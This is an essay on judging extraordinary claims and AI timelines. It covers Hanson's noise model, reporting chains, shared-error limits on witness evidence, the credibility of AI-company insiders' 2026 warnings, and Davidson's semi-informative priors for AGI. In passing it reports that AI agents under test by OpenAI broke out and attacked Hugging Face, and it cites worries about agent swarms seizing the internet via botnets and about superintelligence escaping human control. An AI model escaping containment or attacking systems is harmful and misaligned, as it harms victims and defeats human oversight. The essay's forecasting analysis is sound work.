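His position is risky because people set some priors far too low. His post opens with a remark often attributed to Thomas Jefferson, probably wrongly, that he would sooner believe two Yankee professors would lie than that stones would fall from heaven. The stones were meteorites, which conflicted with an untested belief about what the sky contains but not with any law of physics.

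Hanson's advice is more useful for judging claims about AI. Near-term transformative AI would break no well-tested law, so its prior is high enough that testimony can matter. But bold predictions about it bring attention, money and status. Forecasters should therefore spend most of their effort estimating how often people would make this prediction if it were false. This is hardest to estimate when those people work at AI companies.

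### What noisy reporters do to a warning

Hanson set out the dispute mathematically in *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*. In the model, the probability that a disaster kills more than x people is proportional to x⁻ᵛ. If v is 1, a disaster ten times as large is ten times as rare. A reporter receives a noisy signal about the size of the next disaster and makes a claim about it. He gains from being accurate and from the attention that bigger predictions attract. He doesn't weigh these rewards perfectly, so his claim contains random error.

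Suppose that s is the logarithm of the number of deaths the signal indicates, and that d is the standard deviation of the error in s. Small disasters are more common than large ones, so a frightening signal is more likely to overstate a smaller disaster than to understate a larger one. The best estimate is:

**log of the true size = s − v × d²**

Hanson's post has d where the formula here has d², which is correct if his d means the variance. In either notation, the correction divides the predicted number of deaths by a factor that grows very fast with the noise. If v is 1 and someone warns of a million deaths, the best estimate is about 600,000 if that person is typically off by a factor of 2, about 5,000 if by a factor of 10, and about 10 if by a factor of 30.

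Hanson's working paper *When Do Extraordinary Claims Give Extraordinary Evidence?* concludes that extraordinary claims are extraordinary evidence when they come from people whose reports contain little noise. When noisy people make them, unusual noise is a more likely explanation than an unusual truth. Listeners need to correct for both this noise and the reporter's wish for attention. Hanson thought attention was the bigger problem in practice but admitted he hadn't shown it.

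In Hanson's model, a listener divides the claimed death toll by the same factor whether the warning is of a thousand deaths or a billion. This result, which appears to support Hanson against Yudkowsky, follows from Hanson's assumption that errors have a bell-shaped distribution on the logarithmic scale, which makes gigantic errors even rarer than gigantic disasters. If reporters instead had a small, fixed chance of a delusion about a disaster of any size, larger claims would become steadily less credible, as Yudkowsky expected.

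Yudkowsky also doubted that attention keeps rising with the size of a claim. People would simply not believe a researcher who announced that the greenhouse effect would destroy the galaxy. He suggested that attention-seekers would make claims of whatever size brings the largest reward. If so, their claims are better evidence of what audiences like to hear than of how large the danger is.

### Reporting chains

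Most people hear extraordinary news after several others have passed it on, and Hanson finds that the noise grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In his example, someone receives a signal, with a typical error of a factor of ten, of a disaster big enough to kill everyone. The frequency of disasters is again inversely proportional to the number of deaths. The signal by itself is clear evidence of an unprecedented disaster, but after seven people pass the news along, each adding 10% to the standard deviation, the median estimate is about one death.

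A rough calculation with the formula above shows how this can happen even if nobody lies. Seven increases of 10% nearly double the standard deviation, because 1.1⁷ is 1.95. On a logarithmic scale, the correction depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it nearly quadruples. A listener who would divide the predicted deaths by 200 without the chain would divide them by about 550 million with it. This would reduce a warning of 8 billion deaths to about 15, which is more than Hanson's figure of one but no more useful as a warning.

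Hanson suggests letting only the first few people adapt the message to its context. Everyone after them would repeat something like "Fred said that our best estimate of disaster deaths is one million". Another suggestion is a prediction market, where the person who saw the original signal could bet on it directly and everyone else could look at the price.

A commenter objected that people can go back and check a claim themselves. Molecular biologists don't have to trust a chain of reports that a standard technique for copying DNA works, because they use it in their own labs every day. Hanson agreed, but replied that the most interesting extraordinary claims are rarely that easy to repeat. Another commenter observed that dramatic stories often grow as people retell them. In Hanson's model they shrink, because each listener behaves almost rationally and discounts for noise.

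A long chain of retellings can understate or exaggerate a danger, and the person at the end can't easily tell which. A forecaster who reads a post about a news story about an interview with an AI researcher should find the interview.

### Many witnesses and a shared error

Price also argued that Hume had underestimated the effect of several independent witnesses. Suppose ten people report an event, and each would certainly report it if it happened but has a 25% chance of reporting it if it didn't. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the witnesses' errors are independent, the combined ratio is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. That is enough to raise a claim's probability from one in a million to slightly more than 50%, and with enough such witnesses it could be rational to believe almost any claim.

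But suppose there is also a 5% chance that a shared error would make all ten report the event whether or not it happened. They might have read the same false story or used the same faulty instrument. The probability that all ten report the event if it didn't happen is then at least 5%. The probability that they report it if it did happen can't exceed 100%, so the combined ratio can't exceed 100/5, or 20, even if more witnesses subject to the same error are added.

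| Witnesses | Independent errors | 1% chance of a shared error | 5% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 9 |
| 3 | 64 | 39 | 15 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 91 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 100 | 20 |

With a 5% chance of a shared error, three witnesses provide most of the evidence that any number could. After that, reducing the chance of a shared error helps far more than finding more witnesses. Cutting it from 5% to 0.5% would raise the maximum likelihood ratio from 20 to 200, while a thousand more witnesses would add almost nothing.

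The ratio can also be well below the limit. Ten witnesses like the one in the taxi problem, who are right 80% of the time, would all report a true event correctly only 11% of the time. If they have a 5% chance of a shared error, their unanimous report has a ratio of about 3. When unreliable witnesses all agree, that is a sign that something other than the truth may have caused their agreement.

Ricochet's *ESP and the Other Guy’s Zombie Army* quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes applying similar reasoning to ESP. He argued that believers would never persuade scientists until the scientists thought deception less likely beforehand than ESP. Suppose a reader gives ESP a prior of one in 10 billion and deception a prior of one in a thousand. A long run of correct guesses can rule out luck, but a cheat would produce the same run, so deception remains about 10 million times more probable than ESP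 however long the run becomes. Better controls would help by making deception less likely.

People often fail to allow for this when they learn from each other. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, call them "Credulous Bayesians", who sometimes give other people's statements too much weight, such as when everyone relies on the same sources. Groups often become more extreme after a discussion partly because each member treats every other member's agreement as new evidence. A hundred AI researchers who have read the same few forecasts and talked to one another provide much weaker evidence than a hundred independent witnesses. Averaging their probabilities would not remove an error they share.

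### What a thousand UFO reports can show

UFO sightings are a good test because there are so many of them. Thorstad's *Epistemics* quotes Hanson's reasoning at length. Hanson rates about 5% of the sightings as "strong" because they have many or especially reliable witnesses, physical evidence, or something else that makes them hard to explain. His thousand dramatic cases all come from this group.

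He considers four explanations: observers made mistakes or hallucinated; people lied or fell for hoaxes; secret groups on Earth have amazing devices; or secret groups from beyond Earth have them. He thinks mistakes can explain only a modest fraction of the cases, since most would require something close to gross incompetence. Hoaxes could explain most cases only if many organisations had conspired for decades and spent large sums. He concludes that he must put "substantial weight" on real devices from secret groups in at least some cases.

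Thorstad agrees that hoaxes can't explain most of the sightings, because even the United States government could not have arranged them in countries that were largely closed to it, such as the Soviet Union. But he finds no argument for ruling out mistakes, only Hanson's suggestion that anyone who disagrees should "pay more attention". He also asks why the same reasoning would not support ghosts and witches. Hanson says he has looked at the best evidence for angels, ghosts and fairies and it seems much worse to him, but Thorstad objects that this is another assertion.

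The limit that shared error places on the likelihood ratio makes Thorstad's objection more precise. The thousand cases come from more than 100,000 reports, so the relevant probability is that ordinary human error, worldwide and over more than 80 years, would produce about a thousand cases this baffling without any secret devices. Hanson instead asks whether a typical observer could have been so badly mistaken. If ordinary error had a 50% chance of producing that many baffling cases, the cases together have a likelihood ratio of at most 2. If the chance was 1%, the ratio is at most 100, which would raise a prior of one in 10,000 to only about 1%.

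To give secret devices substantial weight, Hanson would need a much higher prior for them or a strong reason to think ordinary error couldn't have produced these reports. The long history of ghost and witch stories suggests that it could. His own views from 2007 also count against him, because UFOs attract a lot of attention and most people hear about them through a chain of other people. Thorstad has the better argument, but it depends on how often people make such mistakes, and new evidence could change the conclusion. One object that radar, a camera and several unconnected observers all recorded separately would be stronger evidence than another thousand eyewitness accounts, because no single mistake could easily explain it.

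## How far to believe people who work at AI companies

In the second half of 2026, more than a thousand people who build AI systems signed public warnings about them. They say that AI is improving faster than before and will soon do most of the work of improving itself. They also say that AI built this way could escape human control and kill everyone. Whether transformative AI arrives soon depends on the first claim, which a forecaster can accept while thinking the danger is small.

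### What insiders said about speed

In July, employees of several rival companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They saw "a real risk" that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the United States government to support international work on ways to control the pace of progress. One copy of the letter has 1,171 signers, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei.

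Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "since roughly this summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors. He also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, which is close to a forecast of transformative AI. In November, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain".

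Alexandr Wang of Meta made the boldest claim about speed, also in November. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, he thinks the scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable are probably solved. He expects models to automate AI research and improve themselves in "clearly superhuman ways".

### What they said about danger

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes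 both men and their colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years".

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, discussed Hubinger's figure on the BBC the next day. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%.

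Hubinger's figure also implies a view about how soon superintelligence could arrive. In a fuller version of his reply, which NDTV quotes, he says that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. His probability of extinction is therefore roughly his probability that superintelligence arrives within the decade, times his probability that it then kills everyone. If he thinks it would have a 25% chance of killing everyone, he must put the chance of its arrival within the decade above 40%. Even if he were certain that it would kill everyone, he would have to put that chance above 10%.

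Insiders agree more about speed than about danger. Amodei rejects the idea of "some fixed, random probability of disaster" and says the right choices can make the risks very small. Hubinger, who works for him, says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But both say AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### Would they have said it anyway?

The open letter has the most signatures but is weak evidence, because people could sign it without committing to much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises it for letting people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Someone who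 saw only a 10% chance that AI would soon automate AI research could honestly sign, so most of the signers might have signed even if no acceleration were coming.

Hinton's remark about 10% adds little for a different reason. He would probably have said much the same in September whatever the newest systems could do. He first gave a figure of about 10% for an AI catastrophe in 2023 and raised it a year later, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. His view of the timing has changed more. He used to think disaster might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now says perhaps ten years or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026).

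When Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, complained that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research, Hinton answered in October that he was not predicting anything and wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. Huang has reasons to play down the danger, since a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales, but he is right that Hinton's number is not a measurement.

Amodei's warning is more informative than Hinton's because Amodei gives it only under some conditions. He says slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them. But he changed his mind while his company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

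Critics tell Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has confidentially submitted draft documents for a public offering. Claims about speed fit the valuation motive, since investors will pay more for a product that is about to start improving itself. Claims about danger are harder to explain this way. Prospect argues that enthusiasts and doomsayers both end up advertising how powerful the technology is. That may be true, but a company that only wanted to look powerful could talk about curing diseases and leave out extinction.

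Asking for a slowdown is also less of a sacrifice than it looks. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice. People who think the dangers of AI are nonsense have less reason to choose such an employer, so the staff would be unusually worried even if there were nothing to worry about. Marks says that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This could be because senior people see more, or because they were already concerned. The most senior people at Anthropic include its founders, and Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, long before he helped found the company.

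But self-selection doesn't easily explain surprise. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote in a comment on the letter that the speed of progress had surprised her "again and again", no matter how often she updated her predictions. Her colleague Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years evaluating what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock". People who had joined because they expected this speed would not be shocked by it. Chan's and Rahtz's comments are better evidence than the letter itself, although they also show that their earlier forecasts were wrong.

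People at AI companies may be repeating one another's claims, since the leading companies draw on a small group of people who move between them. John Schulman, for example, helped found OpenAI and is now chief scientist of another AI company, Thinking Machines. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that because Anthropic hires for cultural fit, job candidates may praise its practices and give other companies a false idea of how much candidates care. Fears about AI could spread in the same way, if new employees repeat them to fit in. Coxon says that senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. If he is right, they aren't feigning fear for investors, but people can also pick up mistaken beliefs from colleagues in private.

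Through the press, the public mostly hears from whoever says the most dramatic thing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observes that people had said the same thing as Coxon many times before, in one form or another. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. The prediction was wrong, so people do sometimes give this warning when it is false.

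Suppose that 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies and that transformative AI is still decades away. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning this year with a dramatic warning, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Such a resignation is therefore, by itself, almost no evidence that transformative AI is near. Fortune (2026) notes that Coxon's case was unusual because two people still working at Anthropic publicly confirmed some of what he said. Even so, such confirmation is less surprising at Anthropic than it would be elsewhere, because the company has long presented itself as the one most worried about safety.

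Reporters also changed the message as they passed it on. The Irish Times credited Hubinger's 10% to Coxon and moved the deadline from a decade away to 2030. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Outlook India described this as an incident in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", which leaves out that Hugging Face was the victim. Coxon's argument was more careful than many summaries of it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake, given the competitive pressure they are under.

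### What a sacrifice proves

Coxon gave up money to speak by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has some financial interest, but people rarely give up valuable shares for a claim they think is false.

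His sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right, because someone who is sincerely mistaken would make the same sacrifice. The false-report rate includes honest people who are wrong as well as dishonest people, and a sacrifice rules out only the dishonest ones.

An example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a forecaster has a 10% prior for transformative AI within ten years, then hears a researcher at an AI company predict it. Suppose also that if it is coming, there is an 80% chance the researcher would sincerely say so. The table gives three versions of what the researcher would do if it were not coming.

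| The researcher | Says it dishonestly | Says it by honest mistake | False-report rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns shares and joined as a believer | 15% | 45% | 60% | 1.3 | 13% |
| Joined as a believer but gave up her shares | 0% | 45% | 45% | 1.8 | 16% |
| Owns no shares, joined as a sceptic and changed her mind at work | 0% | 8% | 8% | 10 | 53% |

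Removing every suspicion of dishonesty raises the probability only from 13% to 16%. The prospect of losing their shares would also stop some sincere people from speaking, but it should deter those who are right and those who are wrong equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. Because honest mistakes make a bigger difference than dishonesty, forecasters should spend less time asking whether insiders are lying and more time asking what they believed before they were hired and what changed their minds.

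A company's sacrifice can also bear on whether its claims are accurate. Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees, and Amodei said in November that this had begun. The evaluators would be well placed to find out if he had exaggerated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts its own interests.

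### Rivals and predictions

Agreement between rivals should lower the false-report rate, since companies normally have good reasons to belittle their competitors' claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Amodei's essay with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Meta gains little by praising a competitor's model, yet the clearest example of a great change in AI that Meta's Wang gave was a mathematician at Anthropic announcing a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

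AI companies compete for customers, but they share an interest in persuading investors that AI is about to become enormously powerful. They also hire from the same group of people. Their agreement makes it less likely that one company invented the acceleration to get ahead of the others, but it does much less to rule out a mistake they all share.

Specific predictions would help, because a person who expects others to check a claim has a reason to be careful. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. He mentions hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But his worry is about what AI *could* do, so if no such attack happens, he could say that better safeguards prevented it or that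 no swarm tried. Someone would have to test the ability itself, perhaps on a simulated network. His claim that progress has sped up since the summer is easier to check, because evaluators could compare the company's results before and after.

### What builders know about the future

People who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at predicting what it will do to society. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform the world mostly disagree about history. They differ on how far ahead anyone can predict technology and on whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off. Training a language model teaches an engineer very little about either question. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said that his own concern came from being "mildly depressed".

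Critics add that journalists and politicians defer to the industry. When Hinton accepted the 10% figure, his interviewer said only "Wow... oh my God". The linguist Emily Bender laments in Prospect "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which insiders get credulous attention while critics are ignored or treated as token sceptics. Fisher and Severini give an earlier example from 2023. Less than two weeks after many prominent researchers signed a statement about extinction, the head of the United Nations described it as a warning from "scientists and experts", although experts were deeply divided.

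Fisher and Severini sensibly want a wider range of experts, but knowing history doesn't make someone a good forecaster either. They mention Henry Adams, a historian of technology, who predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The best reply to the critics is that insiders learn what AI can do before outsiders. Axios reporters talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened. The reporters concluded that it seemed "reckless not to take them seriously" because these people see models before the public does, but admitted that nobody outside could validate such vague warnings. The attack on Hugging Face supports the argument that insiders know first. One of the models involved was more capable than anything OpenAI had released, and the public learned what it could do because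 it had broken into another company.

This advantage lasts only until the company releases the model, though, because outsiders can then test it themselves. Seeing a model six months early helps a lot in predicting next year's models but much less in predicting the economy of 2036. Insiders' access therefore makes them more reliable about recent progress than about the next ten years.

How much to trust them also depends on which part of the argument they are talking about. They know most about whether AI will soon do most AI research, because that research happens at their companies. They know less about whether superintelligence would quickly follow, which nobody has seen happen. They have no special knowledge of how fast hospitals, factories and governments would change after that. Wang says the remaining gaps are know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation, and no longer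 intelligence. A sceptic could agree and still expect the transformation to take decades, because those may be the slowest parts of the process.

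## Calculating a starting probability from very little information

Testimony multiplies the odds a forecaster already has, so even the most reliable insider's testimony can't determine what the starting odds should be. A forecaster can estimate them without considering how AI works, using only how long people have been trying to build AGI and the fact that they haven't yet succeeded. The calculation is short, but the result depends heavily on how hard the task should have looked before anyone tried it.

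### The rule of succession

Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of N days so far, and asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), a formula called the rule of succession. After three days it gives 80%, whereas dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, which is absurd after so few days.

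*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to AGI, counting years of failure to build it instead of sunrises. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human. The calculations here assume that nobody has built AGI in this demanding sense by the end of 2026.

The chance of success over any number of years follows from a simple thought experiment. Pick the unknown yearly chance at random between 0 and 1. For each year, pick another random number, and call the year a success if that number is smaller than the chance. All of the first n years fail only if the chance is the smallest of n + 1 random numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so this has probability 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, n + m years all fail with probability 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing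 the second probability by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is the probability that m more years will fail after n years already have. Subtracting that from 1 gives:

**chance of success within m more years = m / (n + m + 1)**

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a conference at Dartmouth in 1956. By the end of 2026 the field will have gone 70 years without achieving AGI, so the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12.3%.

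That is probably too high, because the same rule gives ridiculous answers for the early years. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the rule would have given people at the Dartmouth conference a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Under Laplace's assumptions, past failure is the only reason to doubt success in the next year. But people knew before this project began that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson compares the mistake to seeing a building that has stood for a month and guessing that it will stand for only one more.

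The early predictions also depend on the length of the time periods used. Counting in months instead of years raises the estimated chance of AGI within the first ten years from 91% to 99%, and counting in two-year periods lowers it to 83%. After 70 years of failure, the choice hardly matters, since counting in months gives a 12.5% chance for the next decade and counting in years gives 12.3%. The 50% chance of success in the first year is a more serious fault.

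### Davidson's correction

Davidson lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, which this section calls f. It helps to think of the prior as a set of imaginary past attempts. Laplace's rule amounts to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the first real attempt. Davidson keeps the one success but adds failures until successes make up a fraction f of the total. If f is 1/300, there are 299 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance of success in the following year is 1/(1/f + n), and the chance over a longer period is:

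**chance of success within m more years = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)**

With f = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule again. With f = 1/300, Davidson's best guess, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%.

| First-year chance | Years of work for a 50% chance of success | Chance for the first ten years, judged in 1956 | Chance for the next ten years, judged at the end of 2026 |
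|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 91% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Seventy years of failure sharply lower the probability for Laplace's optimist, but they barely change it for someone who started at 1/1,000, because that person already expected the work to take centuries. A common argument against near-term AGI is that researchers have been trying for decades and it has always been said to be just around the corner. Those failures justify giving up a very optimistic view, but they can't take anyone from a moderate probability to a tiny one.

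Using the same f of 1/300, Davidson himself calculated a 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036. His forecast covered the 16 years from the end of 2020, six of which have now passed. Each year without AGI lowers that probability by about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Where the first-year chance comes from

Davidson prefers values of f, the first-year chance, between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and thinks it would be hard to justify anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50. Epoch AI mistakenly gives his best guess for f as 4%, which is the resulting probability for 2036. If f were 4%, the chance over the next decade would be 9.6%.

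Davidson gives most weight to the record of serious scientific fields that set out to build something ambitious but feasible. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. If AGI also had a 50% chance of taking less than 75 years, f, the chance of success in the first year of work, would be 1/76, and the chance of AGI in the next decade would be 6.5%. But the list leaves out fields that failed, and AGI may be harder than most of the successes. Davidson allows for both by assuming only a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of work, which corresponds to f = 1/300.

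The other comparisons are weaker. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, and the data on them are good, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. Davidson also argues that f should be below 1/130 because technologies that transformed work and society have been rare.

Davidson's most useful check is to apply the same method to other technologies. Suppose scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies, and each project is as old as AI research. Under Laplace's rule, the expected number of successes in the next decade would be about 1.2, far more than history suggests. The expected number is about 0.6 with f = 1/100 and about 0.3 with f = 1/300. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5, so he treats 1/100 as a rough upper limit for f.

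He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of at least three in either direction. Dividing f by three lowers the probability for the next decade from 2.6% to 1.0%, while multiplying f by three raises it to 5.6%. Anyone who uses this method should therefore report a range of a few per cent rather than rely on a figure given to one decimal place.

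The choice of starting date matters less. With f = 1/300, starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the probability for the next decade only from 2.6% to 3.0%. Under Laplace's rule, the same change raises it from 12.3% to 27%, which is another reason to distrust that rule.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort because far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He uses percentages because he thinks progress gets harder as a field advances, so that going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years counts about as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

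Total American research effort grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, this method would give the same answers as counting calendar years. But the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year over the two decades before his report, so he uses 11% as his estimate of how fast AI research effort grew. At that rate, each year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years to the end of 2020 count as roughly 159, and the next 16 as 40. The formula then gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, which is double the figure for calendar years. For the ten years from the end of 2026, the same assumptions give about 5%.

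This version depends on continued growth. If the number of researchers levelled off, each new year would add a smaller percentage to the total, and the yearly chance of AGI would fall.

Davidson's third measure counts each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. To compare computing power with research, he estimates that doubling total research effort is worth about five doublings of computing power. He bases this on an OpenAI analysis, which found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, over a period when total research effort roughly doubled.

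With f = 1/300, this approach gives a 13% probability of AGI by 2036 if companies are willing to spend up to $100 billion on a single training run by then, and 7% under a much more cautious assumption about spending. He raised his central estimate to 15% after considering how much computation a human brain performs by age 30 and how much all animal brains performed during evolution. He does not literally believe that AGI requires either amount.

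These versions have the advantage of using information beyond the calendar, but they make it easier to count the growth of AI research and spending twice, once in the prior and again as new evidence. This mistake is less likely with the 2.6% figure because it uses only the calendar and a judgment about difficulty.

### Combining the versions

Davidson gives each of the three methods an initial weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusts the weights according to how well each view predicted the failure to build AGI by 2020.

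He explains why with the example of a button that a coin toss has set to pop with a probability of either 80% or 1% on each press. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%, the average of the two. If the first press is silent, the 1% setting becomes much more likely, and the chance of a pop on the second press falls to about 14%. Similarly, a method that gave AGI a high probability of arriving by 2020 should get less weight in the forecast, because AGI did not arrive by then.

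| AGI by | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 2060 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson published these results in March 2021, and the first row is now out of date. He calculated that the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025. The estimate for the ten years starting at the end of 2026 would be slightly lower still.

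Karnofsky concluded from this work that people who forecast transformative AI don't face an enormous burden of proof. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published it. He also noted that the probabilities are for AGI, and that transformative AI could be more likely because it might not require AGI. But the effects of AGI could come years after its invention, so the figure could be too low or too high for transformation within ten years.

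A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calls the method "useless", arguing that a "first trial" of building AGI is not clearly defined, has no sensible probability and gives no information about later trials. Indeed, nobody in 1956 made a single identifiable attempt at AGI, and the chance of success wasn't the same every year.

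Davidson replies that the trials don't have to be real. The method spreads probability over how much work AGI might take, and a forecaster can choose that spread by estimating how likely the field was to succeed within a century. He also tried models in which researchers must solve several separate problems to reach AGI. These models give AGI almost no chance of arriving in the 1950s, which is more realistic. If the chance of success within a century stays at 25%, requiring two separate achievements raises the probability for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raises it to 6.9%, because the probability removed from the early years moves to later ones.

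So the commenter's objection to the idea of trials doesn't weaken the method much, but the judgment about the first century remains subjective. Davidson concedes that his choice of f might not change if the definition of AGI became slightly easier or harder to meet, which is a weakness because definitions of AGI vary so much. The method also ignores how close current systems are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were far less capable than AGI, but in late 2026 it could make them too low.

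### Is this the most influential century?

Another way to get a prior starts from the whole of human history. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that people should be very reluctant to believe they live at the most influential time. Karnofsky sets out a similar argument, though he says MacAskill's is about the chance of being among the most important people rather than living in the most important century.

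Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total. Only one can be the most important, so spreading the probability evenly gives this century a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 of being that one. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

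The philosopher Toby Ord replied by challenging the choice of prior, which can change the answer enormously. Suppose the most important century is the one that settles humanity's long-term future. That can happen only once, and presumably it hasn't happened yet. Applying the rule of succession to centuries instead of years then gives the present century a chance of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of past centuries. This is about 1 in 500 if we count 500 past centuries, or about 1 in 100 if we count only the 100 or so since civilisation began. The answer no longer shrinks as the future gets longer, so the possibility of a civilisation lasting billions of years is no reason to think nothing decisive will happen soon. But this prior still makes the first century implausibly likely to be decisive.

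Karnofsky thinks it is reasonable to believe that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or that it has a 10% chance of doing so within the next 100 centuries. Either belief gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering most for the launch. This is up to 100 times higher than the range he started with, but he admits that it is still about 100 times too low to match his own view that this century has a 15% to 30% chance of being the most important in one sense or another. To reach that view by Bayes' rule, he needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430.

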